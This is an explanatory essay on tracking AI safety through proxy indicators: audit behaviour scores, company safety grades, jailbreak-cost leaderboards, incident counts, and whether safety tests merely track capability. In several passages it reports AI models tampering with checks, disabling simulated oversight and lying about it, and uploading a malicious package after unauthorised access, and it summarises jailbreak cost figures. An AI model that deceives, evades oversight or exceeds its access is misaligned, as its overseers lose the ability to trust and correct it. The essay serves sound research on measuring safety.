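# Tracking progress on AI safety with proxy indicators, and whether small changes in them should alter decisions

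## What a proxy indicator is, and why AI safety is measured by proxy

A proxy indicator is something people measure because they cannot directly measure what they care about. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, people want to know how dangerous these systems are and how far anyone has reduced the danger. Nobody can measure either directly, so researchers, companies and governments track proxies such as scores on safety tests, how hard it is to break a model's safeguards, counts of incidents and experts' forecasts.

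A developer might report that its new model misbehaves in 4% of simulated test situations, down from 5% for its last model. In one situation, the model handles a company's email and has a chance to cover up its own mistake. In another, it can pass a programming task only by tampering with the checks. Testers run the model through a large set of these situations and calculate a behaviour score, which is the rate (or sometimes the severity) of misbehaviour across the set and has dropped by a fifth in this example.

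How much that drop from 5% to 4% matters depends on three things. The first is validity, or whether a model with a lower score is really less dangerous. The second is noise, or whether the same model could score 5% one day and 4% the next. The third is actionability, or whether anyone would do anything differently at 4% than at 5%.

An indicator can be precise without being valid or relevant to a decision, though people often confuse these qualities. If the testers ran a hundred thousand situations, the drop may be real but concern a kind of misconduct that has little to do with catastrophe. Even a valid and precise score can change without affecting any decision, if the developer would also have released the model at 5%.

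Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" from Claude Opus 5 in misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intended), and as an improvement over two of its other models. Mythos 5.1 went along with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Whether it is the safer model can't be determined from the overall score, because that depends on which of these behaviours matters more.

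Anthropic's result came from an automated audit. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from inside the company, explains the method. One AI system receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate AI system then judges the transcript. The essay calls this "very imperfect" but the best alignment metric available.

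### Target, proxy, options

The target is what one wants to know or improve, in this case the danger from AI systems and how far it has fallen. The 4% is a proxy indicator for that target, and what we infer about the target from it may be wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of model testing and safety, treats this as a problem across the whole field, where scores can improve while the properties they stand for remain uncertain.

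Even a valid test can leave it unclear how much harm a system causes. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, defines validity as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. A test of rude language may measure rude language very well. But halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026).

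Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) and found that 79% relied on pass/fail rates, which leave out how bad each failure is and how often the situation comes up in real use. They illustrate the second omission with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to refuse about 2% of test requests concerning self-harm and about 5% of those concerning hate or toxicity. The second rate is a little over twice the first, but real users also ask for hateful material more often. When each failure rate is multiplied by how common such requests are in a large collection of actual conversations, the gap grows to roughly sevenfold.

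An action space is the set of options a decision-maker has. A developer can release a model, delay it, retrain it, or offer it only to selected customers, while a newspaper reader who sees the same 4% can do very little. An actionable change is a change in an indicator that makes a different option better by enough to justify switching to it. Whether a one-point drop is actionable therefore depends on who is looking at it and what else they could do.

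### Why nobody can read the danger off directly

An aviation regulator can count crashes per million flights. There are enough crashes to count, investigators learn from each one, and the next aircraft is much like the last. AI safety has none of these advantages for the worst outcomes.

First, those outcomes have not happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, discusses "loss of control" scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. The absence of such events so far is consistent with both views. If an irreversible catastrophe did happen, it would be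 too late to apply what we learned from it.

Researchers also cannot stage the dangerous event in order to study it. They cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so they substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that a substitute should predict performance on similar tasks before anyone extends the findings to less similar ones. For example, it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in new data. The rule is sensible, but that threshold is low, because a substitute could meet it and leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

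Researchers also have to test the models that exist, which differ from the models people fear. A few years ago this gap was so wide that safety researchers had hardly any deceptive behaviour to study. It has since narrowed. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. The remaining gap is between current models and systems well beyond human ability. *Alignment is not solved* describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", because researchers can still read a model's outputs and understand them. A training method that lowers the behaviour score of such a model may not work on one whose outputs people can't understand.

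The most awkward problem is that a model may behave well only while someone is watching. Suppose new training lowers the rate of observed deception from 5% to 4%. The model may have become more honest, better at deceiving testers without being caught, or better at telling when they would catch it. Any of these changes could produce the same score. There is also no test of the situation that matters most, in which AI systems hold so much power that people can no longer correct them, because a real test would require giving them that power.

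Events in 2026 made this worry concrete. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

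The model in this case insisted it was in a test and did real damage, whereas the usual fear is that a model will recognise a test and behave well because of it. Either way, the testers can no longer be sure what the score means. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, although the company had published milder examples of the same conduct.

In the follow-up, Anthropic ran a simulated copy of the exercise and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This drop of about 50 percentage points is much larger than the one in the 5%-to-4% case, but the company is still cautious about how far it carries over to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security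 Institute, faced the same uncertainty about harmful conduct in its own test. It called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but could not be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real.

So informed people disagree about the same models. *Alignment is not solved* treats the fall in audit scores during 2025 as strong progress. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also judges most current models to be pretty well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes the opposite view. It describes models that try to appear successful at a task, out of a mix of habits that worked in training, and holds that this would ultimately be catastrophic if nobody fixed it. Its argument does not depend on the models secretly plotting. Most of this disagreement is about validity, so a more precise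 score would not end it.

### Safety progress and capability

Capability indicators measure what AI systems can do. Programming benchmark scores are a familiar example, and 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's case for also watching other signs, including observed productivity gains and the automation of decisions inside companies. Indicators of safety progress measure whether a model misuses its abilities, or how well safeguards hold up under attack. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which must establish whether it actually will misbehave. Alignment testing is still at a very early stage.

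Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control requires an AI system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A behaviour score measures only propensity. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 5% of test tasks and a new, more capable model in 4%. People give the old model a thousand tasks a day, but give the new one ten thousand because it seems more trustworthy. If the test rates carried over to real use, the old model would misbehave 50 times a day and the new one 400 times. The new model's greater capability might also let it do more damage each time.

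Something like this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, and that it was also significantly more capable and used more autonomously than any earlier one. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, which reports the model's test results, explains that because the model had proved so reliable, Anthropic's staff gave it wider access and checked on it less often, which made its rare failures correspondingly worse.

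Anthropic concluded that its best-behaved model probably also carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because skill leads to harder climbs. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which rates the alignment risk as "very low" but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

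The behaviour score still has some use. If two models are equally capable and deployed in the same way, the one that truly misbehaves less is better. But developers rarely keep both capability and deployment the same between releases, and a falling score gives them a reason to loosen limits on both.

### Who has to decide

A developer typically has to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Risk assessments directly inform this decision. Song and colleagues describe thresholds, often set on measurable indicators such as test results, that require specific action once a model crosses them. But the behaviour score may not decide the outcome. Despite Mythos Preview's record-low misconduct, Anthropic limited it to partners, who could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, because of its capabilities, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

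A regulator considering a requirement, such as a rule on what access and permissions AI systems may have in critical infrastructure, typically chooses between imposing it now and waiting for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may be ineffective or harmful while delay may leave society exposed. One developer's drop from 5% to 4% would seldom change that choice, because it is a single comparison between two models and the regulator writes rules for many companies and many future models.

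A funder, such as a charitable foundation, can use the drop to decide which research to pay for only if it can tell what caused the drop. If a particular technique caused it, the people developing that technique may deserve more money, but if the new model simply follows all instructions better, the drop gives the funder no reason to favor any particular safety project.

Even a rough indicator would help a researcher a lot in deciding whether to continue a project or abandon it. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* argues that the only feedback a project gets by default is how well people receive the finished paper, and that without agreed measures of progress the field follows the judgement of a few prominent figures. A researcher whose training method seems to have produced the one-point drop can reasonably take it seriously, because the next step is only a larger test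 and perhaps another month on the method.

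## The indicators in use and how they are chosen

AI safety indicators measure different points on a path from effort to harm. The first are inputs, such as how many people work on safety, how much funding they have and how many papers they publish. The next cover company practice, such as whether a developer tests its models before release and protects employees who report problems. Later ones cover the safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, and human oversight of research done by AI systems. The last cover incidents, where something has gone wrong.

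Indicators near the start of the path are usually easy to collect and available early, but a lot has to go right before more researchers or papers lead to less harm. Incidents are much closer to what people care about, but nobody can count them until they happen. Two other kinds of indicator are harder to place. Behaviour scores from automated audits measure how a model chooses to act, so they belong next to safeguards, while forecasts are judgements about where the whole path leads.

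### Inputs

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes running totals of its work. In late 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 78 model reports, 17 benchmarks and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, which are deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Each conversation adds one to the count whether or not it exposes a serious flaw, and the count doesn't change when a developer fixes a flaw.

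Counting papers has the same problem. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, most of which ignored how bad each failure was. Another 210 like them would double the count but add little knowledge of the danger.

Headcounts are more useful when they are broken down by team, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Suppose a company's safety team grows from 50 people to 100 while the rest of its research staff grows from 450 to 1,900. The safety team's share of the researchers falls from 10% to 5%, and each of its members probably has far more work to check. A funder could use such figures to decide whether a field is short of people, but they wouldn't help a developer decide whether to release a model.

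### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The highest grade in the summer edition, published in July, was a C+.

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that both studies AI and campaigns on it. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, and it intends its index to put reputational pressure on companies. An outside panel does the grading, but the institute chooses what the panel grades and assembles the evidence.

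The process starts with choosing 37 indicators across six domains, 35 of them from the previous edition. They include safety benchmark results, public commitments, and practices such as letting outsiders test a model before release. The two new ones cover how companies respond to serious incidents and what military work they do. For the domain on safety frameworks (published policies that set out which findings about a model call for which safeguards), the institute used a set of indicators from SaferAI, another nonprofit.

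What companies disclose limits the choice of indicators. The institute looked for practices on which evidence exists and companies visibly differ. It left out how much each company spends on protecting its model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because companies rarely publish that information. This is a serious omission, because a thief with those files could run the model outside the company's control.

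Next, the institute collects evidence about each company, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026 for this edition. Most of it comes from the companies' own documents, along with news reports and benchmark results. A 35-question survey fills some of the gaps, though only five of the nine companies answered it. The institute can't independently verify what the companies report and has to assume it is true.

Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance then grade the evidence. Each assigns every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise, using an absolute standard rather than ranking the companies. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. In the governance domain, one reviewer might care most about whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and another about whether employees can report problems without reprisals. The institute keeps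 the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

The rest is arithmetic. Each letter has a number, such as 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 2.3 for a C+ and 0 for an F. The average of the reviewers' numbers is the domain score, and the average of the six domain scores is the overall score. These are the results for four of the companies:

| Domain | Number of indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
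|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | D- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C- | D- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 37 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.87 (D-) |

Because the domains count equally, a company's preparation for extreme risks makes up only a sixth of its score, the same as information sharing. Anthropic's grades in the other five domains average 2.8, which would be a B-, and its D+ in existential safety lowers its overall grade to a C+. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe would do better to look at existential safety alone, where Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six companies fail.

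The letter grades can also make a tiny difference look meaningful. The index appears to round scores down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ despite being much closer to 2.7 (a B-) than to 2.3 (a C+). OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03 from the 2.31 it received in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms, a domain that relies heavily on safety benchmarks, but no better in any other domain. It may have weaker safety practices than Meta, or it may publish less about them. The institute admits it has trouble distinguishing weak practices from limited disclosure, and the problem may be growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, warns that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what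 they report.

A few of the indicators are only loosely connected to safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, though a company could decline to sign and still be careful.

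The Future of Life Institute calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because the public messages of several companies' leaders didn't match what the companies did. This is a problem for its index, which relies heavily on what companies publish. But the index can still help legislators decide whether voluntary promises are enough. Four leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Businesses that buy AI services might also use the grades, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats them as a reason to ask how vendors govern themselves.

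### What it costs to break a safeguard

None of this shows how well a particular model would hold up against someone determined to misuse it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, measures this by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models.

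To look for universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI put together a toolkit that generates attacks automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI calls one universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with this toolkit.

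An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, and one that worked in the cyber domain cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way.

The testers found an attack on Grok for $58. The $14,000 is only a lower bound, because they found no attack on the two strongest models. The true cost for either could be $15,000 or a million dollars, so we can't tell from this figure which of the two is stronger.

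An attacker can also pick the weakest model. If all four could give equally useful help, only the lowest cost of breaking one matters. Doubling the cost of breaking Fable 5 would leave that minimum at $58. Raising Grok's cost to $14,000 would raise the minimum only to Gemini's cost, which is under $300. A government that wanted to reduce misuse would therefore get more from bringing both of the weaker models up to standard than from improving the best ones further.

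These costs are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The costs also cover only the search, and once someone shares a universal jailbreak, the next person may pay almost nothing. The cost of getting an answer also doesn't measure how much that answer would help with a real attack.

UK AISI has published a different measure, the time experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Expert time is probably closer to what a skilled, persistent attacker would face, because people learn from failed attempts. But an automated toolkit is easier to repeat in the same way on the next model, and its results don't depend on who was on the testing team.

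Gray Swan instead reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards, and has done so for 54 models. For chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. This measure makes it easy to compare new models soon after release, but attackers don't usually stop after one attempt.

Repeating a dangerous request can make an AI model much more likely to comply at least once. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on 735 dangerous requests it had selected from 180,000 real conversations. The models were working as agents, so they could take actions as well as write replies. They complied in about 15% of runs, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figure rose to 28.8% when Arena counted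 a request as successful if it worked at least once in five tries.

Testers who want to know how often a model gives in over five tries have to measure it, because no simple formula derives that rate from the rate for one try. The weakest model in Arena's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If tries were independent, the chance of it complying at least once in five would be 1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵, or about 95%. The actual figure was 68.3%. The likely reason is that the model refuses some requests almost every time and complies with others almost every time, so repetition helps only with the ones in between.

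A model that refused every request would score perfectly on all of these measures but be useless. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to address this with a safety index launched in December 2026. The index, described in the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The requests come from five sets of tests, one of which checks whether refusals hold up against common attack methods.

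But a combined score can hide the number that matters most. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92. A model that refuses 92% and answers 92% gets the same score, although it lets through four times as many harmful requests. A company choosing a model for customer service might reasonably prefer the second model, but someone worried about biological weapons would want to see the refusal rate by itself.

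Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. It tests open-weight models without the extra filters a company might add, because a motivated attacker could run them that way. Counting refusals can miss what an agent does before it refuses. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, a model took some action before refusing.

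### Oversight of research that AI systems do

AI systems do a growing share of AI development. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of the new code at Google. That figure measures how much code AI writes, but not how carefully people check it. The risk may be small if engineers read every line, but if they approve most changes without looking, an AI system could introduce serious errors, or even sabotage the code, without anyone noticing for months.

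To find better measures, Chan and colleagues began with the ways automation could matter. It could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. It could also widen what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's staff can properly review 1,000 code changes a week, and AI raises the number of changes from 1,000 to 3,000. The staff review as many changes as before, but 2,000 a week now go through without proper review.

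They then proposed 14 metrics related to these concerns. Some come from experiments, such as testing whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage the company's research. Others come from staff surveys or from company records, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing power, or a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. For each metric, they considered what it would show, how hard it would be to collect, how it could mislead, and whether companies would mind sharing it.

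These considerations often conflict. Companies already publish results on tests of AI research skills, so these are easy to get, but the tests leave out much of the messiness of real research. Tracking how many pieces of AI-generated work turn out to have defects, and how much human review each one had, would measure the oversight gap much more directly, but it would take a lot of work. A company would have to record which parts of a project AI had produced and agree on what counts as a defect, which is hard even for a scientific paper. The company also might not want to publish the result.

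Chan and colleagues say that no single metric is enough, because each can change for reasons unrelated to automation or oversight. Spending on computing power may rise because chips have become more expensive. The number of researchers may stay high even when AI does most of the work, if the company still needs people for the few tasks that AI can't do. Metrics that are ambiguous alone can be informative together. For example, it may be fine for a company to leave more of its important decisions to AI, but it is much more worrying if defects in AI-generated work are rising at the same time.

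Even a good set of metrics could miss the most important change. Suppose AI can do everything in a research project except decide which ideas to pursue, so the project has to wait for people to decide. When AI learns to do that too, research might speed up dramatically, but the share of tasks that AI does would rise only slightly, perhaps from 95% to 100%. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, so there may be little time left to act once those metrics show a problem.

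Companies would have to supply most of the data, and they might understate how much they have automated because they want to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry, and that outside groups estimate what they can from public sources. Inside a company, the same metrics could help managers decide when to hire more reviewers or take away some of an AI system's permissions.

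### Why a rising incident count can be good news

A count of incidents leaves out any that nobody noticed and ignores how severe each one was, even though incidents seem like the most convincing indicator because they really happened. For example, a count of the four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic examined would give the one that spread a malicious package the same weight as the milder ones.

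Any count of incidents depends on how many happen and what share of them people find and report. Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and companies report 20% of them. The next year they install better monitoring, the number of incidents falls to 80, and they report half. The count doubles from 20 to 40 even though incidents fell by a fifth. A new law requiring companies to report incidents could have the same effect.

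A falling count can be misleading too. Chan and colleagues include attempts by AI systems to subvert research among their 14 metrics, but they point out that a system might try to avoid detection, so the recorded number could be far too low. People also have to agree on what to count, because an AI system that deletes experimental results may be trying to hide something or may have misunderstood an ambiguous instruction.

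Wider use of AI will also raise the incident count even if each system becomes safer. Incidents per thousand monitored tasks is therefore a better measure than the total. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how severe each incident was, how they discovered it and whether the system appeared to be pursuing a goal.

Companies could also estimate how many incidents they miss. If monitoring catches half of the sabotage attempts that testers plant, and the company has recorded 40 real incidents, the true number may be around 80. This estimate would be too low if a system trying to hide were harder to catch than one following a tester's instructions. But it would give the company some idea of whether a rise in recorded incidents from 20 to 40 came from worse behaviour or better monitoring.

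The Future of Life Institute's new indicator on incidents covers how a company responded as well as what happened. This makes sense because counting incidents alone would penalise companies that look hard for problems and publish what they find. A regulator would have the same reason to be careful about punishing a company just for reporting more incidents than its competitors.

### Criteria for choosing a proxy

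Five criteria cover most of what matters in choosing among these indicators:

- There should be a causal link to harm, meaning that someone can explain step by step how an improvement in the indicator would lead to less of it.
- The cost should be low enough that people can repeat the measurement whenever they need it.
- The result should arrive in time to affect the decision.
- It should be hard to improve the number without improving safety.
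- There should be a named user, a particular person or organisation that might do something different because of the result.

Few indicators do well on all five. FAR.AI's leaderboard has a shorter causal link to harm than the AI Safety Index, at least for misuse, because the higher the price of getting past a model's safeguards, the fewer people will get its help with an attack. But the leaderboard has almost no bearing on whether an AI system would cause harm on its own initiative. The AI Safety Index covers that danger and many others, but its links to harm are longer and less certain. A good whistleblowing policy, for instance, reduces harm only if an employee notices a problem, reports it, and persuades someone to act.

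The leaderboard is also quicker to update than the index. Once the toolkit exists, FAR.AI can run it on each new model, and plans to do so as models come out. The index requires a survey, a large body of evidence on nine companies and seven experts to review it, and it comes out twice a year. A developer that fixed a serious problem the day after the institute stopped collecting evidence would get no credit until the next edition.

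Companies could game either indicator. A developer could block the kinds of attack that FAR.AI is known to use and remain vulnerable to others, which is one reason to keep some attacks secret, as FAR.AI does. A company that wanted a better grade in the index could publish more documents without changing much else. Experts who can compare those documents with news reports and the company's record would be harder to fool, but they can judge only the evidence they see.

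Which indicator to use depends mostly on who is using it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a minimum level of protection in the AI systems they buy. An official making such a purchase needs to know how the particular model performs, and the company's overall grade would be a poor substitute. The index is more useful to a legislator deciding whether to replace voluntary commitments with binding rules, because the price of breaking four models doesn't show whether companies keep their promises.

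## Whether a proxy measures safety or something else

A correctly calculated indicator can still mislead. It may not measure what it is named after, or it may measure that very well even though improvements in the indicator don't reduce the danger.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is named after. A test of honesty has construct validity if the models that score well are more honest. A proxy has surrogate validity, which is a stronger property, if an intervention that improves the proxy also improves the target.

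A thermometer has construct validity because it measures body temperature accurately. But whether a lower reading is a good surrogate for recovery from a bacterial infection depends on the treatment. The right antibiotic lowers the patient's temperature by clearing up the infection, while paracetamol lowers it even as the bacteria keep multiplying. Surrogate validity therefore depends on how someone improved the proxy.

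Something similar could happen with a sound test of honesty. A developer might train its model on thousands of conversations until it stops lying to users, and its score would rightly go up. But the model might be just as likely as before to sabotage code when it works alone for hours, because the training never covered that situation.

Researchers can investigate construct validity using test scores alone, and most of the evidence concerns it.

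### Safety tests that track general ability

A safety test might actually measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked dozens of tests for this problem. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements, which is easy to do if a more capable model automatically scores better on tests labeled as safety tests.

They started with 26 chat models (models trained to act as assistants) and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a matrix, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capabilities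 score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results:

capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This component captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so a single number could summarise most of the differences between them.

For each safety test, they then ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are *n* models, no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

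ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues call it the capabilities correlation and report it as a percentage.

Here is the whole calculation for four imaginary models, with higher scores always meaning safer on the three safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Resisting flattery |
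|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.65 | 45 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.45 | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 20 | 0.07 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 2.03 | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| Correlation with capabilities score | | | | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

With only two ability tests whose results broadly agree, the first principal component gives them equal weight, so the capabilities score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2. Model A is 1.26 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 1.07 below in maths, so its score is (−1.26 − 1.07)/√2 = −1.65. The truthfulness ranking matches the capabilities ranking except that B and C swap places. The squared differences in rank therefore sum to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

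We would expect a fifth model much more capable than D to do very well on truthfulness, even if nobody had worked on making it truthful. We would also expect it to flatter people more.

To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests that measure nearly the same thing. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The correlation between pairs of their own capability tests averaged 67.5%. They treated anything below 40% as low, which is a reasonable place to draw the line but still a judgement call. These are some of their results for chat models:

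| Test | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
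| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests when attacked | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety tests it examined were highly correlated with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which were common measures of alignment at the time, reward answers that people like, and people like answers from more capable models. A model can also know what is right without doing it. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS, but they were more sycophantic and knew more about dangerous biology.

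Small changes in how researchers calculate a score can affect what it measures as much as the choice of topic does. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. But the Brier score, a popular measure on which lower is better, adds a second term to the calibration error. In this simple case, that term is the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong, which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated. When Ren and colleagues compared models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

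### Evidence from newer models

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 tests and found the same kind of problem. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. The findings held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

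BBQ, a widely used test of bias, can also pick up poor reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other tests of bias. Even so, it is often the only bias result that developers publish for a new model.

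The evidence is less clear for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks.

When Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to about 40 models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks rose to 0.34. The uncertainty is large enough that both changes could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

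Whether a proxy measures safety or something else still depends on the test, as Ren and colleagues found, but people shouldn't rely on a particular figure from 2024 or on one from a handful of models. Wang and colleagues at first found what looked like a trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02.

Developers' choices seem to matter a lot too. Wang and colleagues found that models from different companies could have similar capability scores but quite different safety scores. This would be hard to explain if safety tests measured only capability.

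### What a high or low correlation means

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models probably make fewer careless mistakes, such as misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong file, so a good test for such mistakes should show this correlation.

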